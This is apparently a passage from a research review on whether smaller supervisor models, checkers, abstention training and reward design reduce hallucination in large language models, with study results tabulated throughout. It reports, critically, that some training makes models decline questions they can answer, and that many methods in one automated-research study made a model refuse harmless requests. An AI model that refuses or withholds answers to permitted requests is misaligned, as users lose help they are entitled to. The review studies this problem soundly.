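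The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy peaked, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had barely learned them. With longer training, accuracy closely followed a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. In the extreme case, where every training fact was unknown and training ran to the end, the model became worse at using knowledge it already had. Its accuracy on questions the original model had always answered correctly was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point.

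Later experiments support this. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left out the new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, and that mixing old facts back in only partly helped.

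Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. They suggest that it falls back on whatever kind of response the training data paired with unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia dataset:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
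- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels, but not matched to what the model found unfamiliar, its responses no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

So training data needs abstentions on questions that the model being trained can't answer, not just many abstentions. A small supervisor would instead put them on questions that the supervisor itself can't answer.

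### What a small supervisor's labels would contain

Suppose the large model has learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and the small model has learned 40 of those 70 and no others. On the remaining 60 questions, the small model can either decline to answer or guess.

| Questions | Number | Label if the small model admits ignorance | Label if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know the answer | 40 | Correct answer | Correct answer |
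| Only the large model knows | 30 | "I don't know" | Usually a false answer |
| Neither model knows | 30 | "I don't know" | Usually a false answer |

What follows from this table is reasoning, because none of the studies described here trained a large model on a smaller model's abstentions.

The 40 correct labels contain no fact that the large model lacks, so they avoid the knowledge mismatch. An expert who answered all 100 questions correctly would include 30 facts that are new to the large model. Knowing less is therefore an advantage for the supervisor here, though the advantage would be smaller if the small model had specialised in some field and knew things the large one didn't.

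Guessing loses this advantage. Up to 60 labels would then be claims that the large model has no grounds for, and most would be false. The harm they would do is hard to estimate because Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts, in case these behave differently from real ones. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), a study of training one model on another's outputs, reports that the student can also pick up its teacher's overconfidence, which turns uncertainty into hallucination on factual questions.

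If the small model says "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer, a large model that copied its labels exactly would withhold 30 answers it knows, but it might not copy them exactly. The label is "I don't know" for all 30 questions the large model can't answer and for 30 of the 70 (43%) it can. If the large model can't predict which of its own facts the small model lacks, then for any question it knows, the correct answer is more likely than "I don't know" to be the label. A model that always gives its most likely response would then answer all 70 and decline the other 30, which is ideal.

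A small model mostly lacks the rarer facts, and the large model can probably distinguish rare facts from common ones. The large model could therefore learn to withhold the rare ones, which are often the reason for using it.

A developer could also drop the labels that are probably wrong, as *Trust Functions* does. That leaves the 40 questions both models can answer, which are likely to be the easy ones. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, a study of mathematics problems, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that simply removing wrong labels could leave the strong model weak on hard questions. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training on easy facts, which the model always got right, gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right only some of the time.

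### Labels based on another model's ignorance

Cheng and colleagues ran the closest test of the cautious supervisor. They trained Llama 2 7B on "I don't know" labels based on gaps in its own knowledge or in that of Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Whose ignorance set the labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rightly declined | Declined although known |
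|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral's | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan's | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

With another model's labels, Llama gave fewer wrong answers but also far fewer correct ones. Using Baichuan's labels instead of its own, it gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 19.7 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. The labelling models were the same size as Llama, so the test shows the effect of different knowledge rather than of a smaller supervisor. The other models' datasets also had more "I don't know" labels, which may partly explain why Llama answered fewer questions. A small supervisor's dataset would also have more of these labels.

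Llama declined many questions it could answer even when its training labels were based on gaps in its own knowledge. Preference training, in which the model learned to favour correct answers over "I don't know" on questions it knew, largely corrected this and raised correct answers to 39.3%. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also describes how training can make a model too cautious or too ready to answer, and bases its labels on the model's internal beliefs to avoid both.

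A supervisor that sees only "I don't know" can't tell whether the model had the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of training from human preferences. Annotators reward abstention as safe whether or not the model knew the answer, so the model can learn to decline questions it could answer.

One remedy is to use the large model's own answers as labels when they are likely to be correct. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question correctly. When the estimate was above 80%, they used the model's own answer as the label. Otherwise, they used a weak label adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, accuracy on science questions was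 90.6%, compared with 88.1% for ordinary weak labels and a ceiling of 93.4%.

In the example of 100 questions, this method would ideally keep all 70 of the large model's answers and use the small model only for the other 30. But the researchers tested it on yes-or-no tasks with no option to abstain, and they needed true labels from other datasets to train the large model's self-assessment.

### TruthRL

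Reinforcement learning needs no "I don't know" labels, because the model tries both answering and abstaining and learns which gets more reward. The best-known example is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in September 2025. It gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The model writes several responses to each question, and training favours those with an above-average reward. If one response abstains and another is wrong, their rewards are 0 and −1, so training favours abstaining. With a two-way reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both would get −1 and training would favour neither. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores above average exactly when wrong responses outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold calculated above.

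The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
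| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on true answers made the model hallucinate more, as expected from the knowledge-mismatch argument. With the three-way reward, the model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers and about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions. When the model also had retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct ones rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

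Training on "I don't know" labels also made the model decline questions in a subject the labels didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tested the models on school mathematics, which they were not trained on. The model fine-tuned with those labels declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the one trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This is another reason to prefer a reward to fixed labels, at least if the supervisor can judge answers reliably.

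Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is *a*, answering pays when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, or when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. These results are for one set of questions, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
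| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased caution, avoiding 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions while losing only 1.1 correct ones. Raising it again avoided another 3.6 wrong answers but lost 6.1 correct ones.

Wei and colleagues name Llama 3.3 70B as the judge in *TruthRL*, where it compared each answer with a reference answer. The judge was usually much larger than the model in training, since the main trained models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and others ranged from 3 to 70 billion. A small model might manage the comparison, but a supervisor with the reference answers no longer knows less than the model it supervises. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists five similar methods from 2025 and 2026, all of which also depend on tasks where someone can establish the right response.

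### How a checker's mistakes move the threshold

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a simple rule-based verifier. The trained model then gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but judging by the published scores, it answered none correctly and abstained on about 96%. They explain that the judge was better at recognising partly correct answers and subtler errors. The fixed rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model learned to abstain.

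The same arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a checker accepts a share *q* of correct answers and a share *m* of wrong ones, and the rewards are +1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for an abstention. If *q* is greater than *m*, answering pays when *p* is above

(0.5 − *m*) / (*q* − *m*)

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays above |
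|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 50% confidence |
| Strict | 60% | 0% | 83% confidence |
| Very strict | 45% | 0% | Never |
| Lenient | 100% | 30% | 29% confidence |
| Very lenient | 100% | 50% | Always |

A supervisor that knows less can teach a model to guess or to hold back, depending on which mistakes the supervisor makes. Real checkers may be close to the middle between the two. If the error rates of Jev and GPT-6 Astra were the same in training as on document-based claims, training with Jev would favour answering when the model is more than about 46% confident, and training with Astra when it is more than about 61% confident.

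These rates would vary with the subject for a small supervisor that judges from memory. If it rejects whatever it doesn't recognise, *q* is close to zero for the 30 facts that only the large model knows, and the large model learns to withhold them. If it accepts whatever sounds plausible, *m* is high on the same subjects and training rewards guessing.

Kang and colleagues found that a reward model did more harm when it overrated unfamiliar claims than when it scored them low. They trained two reward models to score facts in biographies and in plot summaries of books and films. The first learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and overrated unfamiliar claims. The second was built on Llama 2 7B and learned from that model's own answers. Most of the unfamiliar claims in those answers were false, so it learned to score such claims low. Training with the second reward model raised the share of true facts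 in biographies to 64%, compared with 53% for the first. In plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%. The number of true facts was about the same with both.

However, the cautious reward model and the model it trained were both built on Llama 2 7B, so a claim unfamiliar to one was usually unfamiliar to the other. Low scores therefore discouraged few facts that the trained model knew. An equally cautious small reward model would also discourage facts that a larger model gets right.

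### Three numbers to report together

The error rate alone would make the rule-based verifier look like the best supervisor in *TruthRL*, with only 3.6% wrong answers. Accuracy alone would favour the two-way reward, which produced a model that never abstains. Even a combined score can mislead. In the example of 100 questions, suppose that every guess is wrong:

| Behaviour of the large model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
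|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Copies a cautious small supervisor | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Declines only what it doesn't know | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Copying the supervisor removes all of the large model's hallucinations but also 30 of its correct answers, so the combined score stays the same. A study of small supervisors therefore needs to report the large model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after training.

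An evaluation should also report how many abstentions were justified. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out tasks, uses paired cases to measure both too little and too much abstention. For factual questions, researchers can make the trained model answer the ones it declined. If it gets many of them right, the supervisor has taught it to withhold what it knows.

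## Is it the small model that lowers hallucination, or something else?

Suppose a developer adds a small supervisor model to a chatbot, and the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 7%. The supervisor may account for little of the drop, because adding it usually changes other things at the same time, and some of those changes would lower hallucination without a second model.

### What else could explain a gain

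Hallucination may fall for reasons other than the small model. A checker such as MiniCheck needs source documents, and the large model might have made fewer errors if the developer had given it the same documents. Extra computation can also help, because a system that writes several drafts has more chances to avoid an error than one that answers once. Training may have made the large model decline more questions, which removes wrong answers even if it declines at random. Checking may also help no matter which model does it, in which case the large model could check its own answer.

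To separate these explanations, researchers can run the same questions through set-ups that differ in one respect at a time. The numbers here are invented:

| Set-up | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 20 |
| Large model with documents | 12 |
| Large model with documents, checking its own answers | 8 |
| Large model with documents, checked by a small model | 7 |

The documents account for 8 of the 13 points, the second look for 4 and the small model for 1. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the small model with all 13.

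Huang (2026) asks for similar controls in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. Comparisons of systems that choose what to search for should use the same document collection, report separate scores for finding evidence and for answering, and count searches and model calls. A method that can revise its text should be compared with methods given the same budget of tokens or time.

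Abstention needs its own control, which is declining the same number of questions at random. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, declining 10 at random removes about 2 wrong answers and 8 correct ones. A supervisor has taught the model something about its limits only if the model's abstentions remove more wrong answers than random ones would.

Few studies of small supervisors include such controls, and when they do, the results can cast doubt on the small model's role. In DSCC-HS, two identical small models, which should have had no effect, produced nearly half of the full system's gain on TruthfulQA. TruthRL and the binary retrieval-augmented reward both cut wrong answers sharply without a supervisor smaller than the models they trained.

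### Models that check themselves

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to take the second look themselves. Their method, VeriFY, builds a training example from a trivia question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a related question that probes the answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something that would follow from it.
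3. The model answers the probing question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, now with the probing question and its answer in view.
5. Gemma 3 27B judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the two agreed, or if the first answer was wrong and the two disagreed. Some examples therefore contain false answers. The researchers left these in the text but excluded them from the training objective so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat them. After training, the model goes through the steps by itself before it replies.

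According to the paper's summary, VeriFY cut factual hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3%, depending on the model. It also lowered recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall is the share of questions a model still answers, out of those it knows the answer to. The table gives results for two of the eight models on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
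| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained to decline what it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Untrained, but abstains when its repeated answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| Trained to decline what it had got wrong | 33.5 | 5.7 | 60.8 |
| Untrained, but abstains when its repeated answers disagree | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 |
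| VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 |

VeriFY reduces wrong answers by making the model abstain, mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. It made Gemma 2 9B decline about 15 more questions in every 100, which removed about 12 wrong answers and 3 correct ones. Declining that many at random would have removed about 3 wrong answers and 12 correct ones.

For Gemma 2 9B, sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed did almost as well, without any training. The same method failed on Qwen2.5 3B, which declined 83% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B lost about a quarter of its correct answers. A model apparently needs some ability to check itself for this to work. If that ability grows with size, the large models that a small supervisor is meant to oversee are also the ones that need it least.

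Self-checking can miss errors that a model makes consistently, though. Huang points out that repeated answers that disagree can expose a guess, but answers that agree are not independent evidence. A model that has wrongly learned that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia will give that answer every time. A separate supervisor could catch the error if it had learned the right capital or had a document that names it.

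*MARCH* has one Llama model with 8 billion parameters check its own answers against retrieved documents. The model plays three roles. As the solver, it answers a question from the documents. As the proposer, it breaks that answer into short questions, each paired with what the solver claimed. As the checker, it answers those questions from the documents without seeing the solver's text, so that a fluent answer cannot influence it. The reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the solver's claims and −1 otherwise. The method focuses on numbers, which models often misquote.

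On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a source document fully supports an answer, the model's score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after training on biomedical questions and to 80.1% after training on general ones. The untrained model had the source documents too, so access to them does not explain the gain. The trained model's scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose which version to report by its average score on the evaluation benchmarks.

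The team also tested whether it helps to train the model as a checker as well as a solver. The score on FACTS Grounding rose from 77.1% to 81.5% with biomedical questions but fell from 80.1% to 76.6% with general ones. A better checker consistently helped on questions that require connecting several documents.

### Smaller and larger teachers

The VeriFY study also comes closest to directly testing a small supervisor on factual errors. Altinisik and colleagues trained some models on examples whose answers came from a different model. From these examples, a model learns to abstain where the other model was wrong rather than where it would have been wrong itself.

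The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Trained model | Before training | Its own examples | Examples from the same family | Examples from another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 10% | 12% (Gemma 2 2B) | 20% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 10% | 13% (Qwen2.5 3B) | 31% (Gemma 2 9B) |
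| Gemma 2 2B | 41% | 18% | 32% (Gemma 2 9B) | 36% (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41% | 14% | 26% (Qwen2.5 7B) | 41% (Gemma 2 2B) |

Examples from a smaller model in the same family worked nearly as well as the model's own. With examples from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B gave 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 6 fewer correct ones. Examples from a larger model in the family helped less, as the knowledge-mismatch argument predicts, probably because the larger model is right more often, so its examples contain fewer abstentions and more facts that the smaller model lacks.

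Training on examples from another model family hardly reduced wrong answers, because the trained models still answered almost everything. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite problem, with Llama declining too often when its training labels were based on which questions Mistral or Baichuan couldn't answer. A mismatched supervisor can evidently make a model decline too rarely or too often.

This is encouraging for small supervisors from the same family, but Gemma 2 2B did not work alone. Gemma 3 27B wrote the probing questions and judged agreement, and the researchers used true answers to select the examples. The large models also did best with their own examples, so the small models contributed nothing the large ones could not supply themselves.

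Developers more often use a larger model to teach a smaller one. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether this reduces unfaithful statements. Ordinary fine-tuning treats one next word as right and all others as wrong. After "The student did well in", the training text might continue with "physics", though "maths" would be nearly as good. A soft label instead gives the teacher's probability for every possible next word. The researchers trained the smaller model on both the actual next word and the soft labels, adding a weighted penalty for differing from the teacher to the ordinary training penalty.

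The table shows the share of news summaries that the source article supported. For each pair of models, it uses the largest teacher weight that the researchers report.

| Teacher and student | CNN/Daily Mail, ordinary labels | With soft labels | XSum, ordinary labels | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion to 7 billion | 86.3% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion to 8 billion | 93.5% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
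| Qwen2.5, 32 billion to 7 billion | 92.3% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 77.6% |

The gains are between 0.2 and 2.4 points, and a second measure of hallucination got worse for Llama 2 on both datasets. VeriFY and MARCH had much larger effects, but on other tasks. It is also unclear whether the teacher's size mattered, because soft labels from a model no bigger than the student might have reduced overconfidence just as well.

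### Signals inside the large model

Some methods look for warning signs in the large model's own activity while it writes. DESCAPE, which Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Look Before You Leap*, starts by switching off part of the model. The researchers disabled one component in several neighbouring layers at a time and found the group of layers that mattered most for producing correct facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 12 to 18. For a candidate next word, the signal is

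*δ* = log *p* − log *p*₀

Here *p* is the word's normal probability and *p*₀ its probability with those layers disabled. The signal is high for names and numbers and near zero for words such as "the". Extreme spikes are more common when the model is hallucinating. A small add-on network learns to estimate *δ*, so the model does not have to run twice for each word. DESCAPE then lowers the scores of words with an extreme signal and raises the scores of words with a moderately high signal.

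DESCAPE's results are mixed. In biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 47.1% to 67.2%, but for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B it rose by less than one point. Llama's exact-match score on one set of short questions fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, Mistral improved from 35.2% to 41.2%, but it improved as much with ordinary beam search, which keeps several possible continuations open while writing. DESCAPE also uses beam search, so the extra computation alone can explain that gain.

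*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLask, a method that tracks how the predicted next word changes from layer to layer. When a layer abruptly reverses the direction of change, DeLask blends that layer's output with the previous layer's. With DeLask, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 41.7% on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and from 71.6% to 72.7% on TriviaQA.

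A probe reads the model's activity without changing it. In the simplest kind, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, the estimated probability of a hallucination is

σ(*w* · *u*)

The list *u* contains the numbers that describe the large model's activity at one layer and one position in the text. The list *w* contains a learned weight for each number, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe has about 8,000 weights.

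Such probes can work well. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes flagged unsupported names and other details while Llama 3.3 70B was writing, with almost no extra computation. They reached an AUC of 0.87, while a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers reached 0.71. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct item, so guessing gives 0.5.

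A probe is an extremely small supervisor, but it has no factual knowledge of its own and does not read the answer as text. It only detects a signal that the large model has already computed. Its success supports the view that large models often have usable information about their own errors, but it does not show that a less capable model can judge a more capable one. A probe can also miss falsehoods that the large model has firmly learned, because the model's internal activity may look much the same when it states them as when it states facts.

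### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far training can go without a better teacher. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failures in small public models, one failure at a time. One of the ten is hallucination, defined only as making claims that a supplied source does not support. Another is concealing uncertainty, which means answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

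For hallucination, the agents worked on Llama 3.2 3B. Each agent had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, see the scores on two families of faithfulness benchmarks, and try again. A monitor rejected any method that took training data from the agents or from a larger model, so across all ten failures, most methods used examples drawn from the model's own outputs, templates and public datasets. A typical method for hallucination used about 2,800 examples.

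The top method for hallucination beat the untrained model on SummEdits, a summary-checking test that the agents never saw. The gain held when the researchers ran their selected method on a larger model. Across the ten failures, these larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the originals. The researchers carried over a training recipe to the larger model, without having the small model supervise it.

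The recipe may have made the trained model worse at following instructions. Its score fell by roughly ten points, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

A separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model shows why researchers need to control for refusals. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 on a combined safety score, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method they accepted scored 21.6. Of the 73 attempts they rejected, 69 had the same problem.

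### Supervisors of different sizes

If the small model itself lowers hallucination, the size of the reduction should depend on how capable that model is. Few studies have varied the supervisor's size while keeping the questions and the supervised models the same.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had seven small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, read answers that GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and four other models had written from documents. A classifier then used each small model's internal activity to predict whether the answer contained a hallucination. Unlike a probe on the large model, this method uses a separate small model as the supervisor, so it works even when the large model's internal activity is inaccessible. The best AUC for each small model was between 0.81 and 0.84, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly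 better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

This similarity arises partly because every classifier also received a score from the same separate checker, HHEM-2.1. On LLM-AggreFact, all seven readers had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, below the 75% of a MiniCheck model with 0.77 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the gap to the short documents in the readers' training data. If they are right, suitable training matters more here than size.

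*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise reports no reliable difference between detectors with 7 and 13 billion parameters, though it had only four usable training runs of each. In *HALLMARK* (2026), four Qwen3 models without a search tool judged whether citations were genuine. All four performed close to chance and called nearly every citation false, usually with a stated confidence of 95%. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

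| Study | What the supervisor did | Supervisor's parameters | Result, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Detected unfaithful answers | 0.5 to 9 billion | AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, with no steady rise |
| *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Detected unfaithful answers | 7 and 13 billion | No reliable difference |
| *HALLMARK* | Judged citations from memory | 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion | All near chance |
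| FaithLens | Checked claims against documents | 3 and 8 billion | Macro-F1 of 83.4 and 86.4 |
| Aligner | Rewrote answers by 11 models | 2, 7 and 13 billion | TruthfulQA up 4.5%, 4.0% and 6.0% on average |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Supplied training examples for Gemma 2 9B | 2 and 9 billion (itself) | About 12% and 10% wrong answers |

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) also compares three model sizes, but each model checked its own answers, so the supervised model changed along with the supervisor.

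Only Aligner and VeriFY measured the effect on the supervised model's answers, and both found small differences between supervisor sizes. This suggests that a cheaper, smaller supervisor may do nearly as well as a large one. It also fits the suspicion that much of the benefit comes from the documents, the training data or the second pass over the answer, which stay the same when the supervisor is smaller.

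### Cost and speed

Checking usually takes less text than answering. In one comparison on mathematics problems, *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per problem to write solutions and 193 to check those of a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same success rate. Having a large model check an answer may therefore be practical when one check is enough.

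Suppose a large model reads a 2,000-token document and writes a 500-token answer containing 30 claims. Checking the answer claim by claim against the whole document means reading about 60,000 tokens, 24 times as many as the model processed to produce the answer. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a checker a hundredth of the size could do this with about a quarter of the computation used to produce the answer. If the large model instead reread the document and its answer once, it would roughly double the computation.

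Prices can differ even more. GPT-6 Astra could check almost none of the claims on a budget just large enough for Jev to check them all.

Methods that work inside the large model can add even less overhead. DESCAPE made generation take about 1.1 times as long, and a probe adds almost no time. Both need access to the model's internal activity, which its developer has but most customers do not. A company that rents a leading model through an online service cannot attach a probe to it but can run a small checker on every answer it receives.
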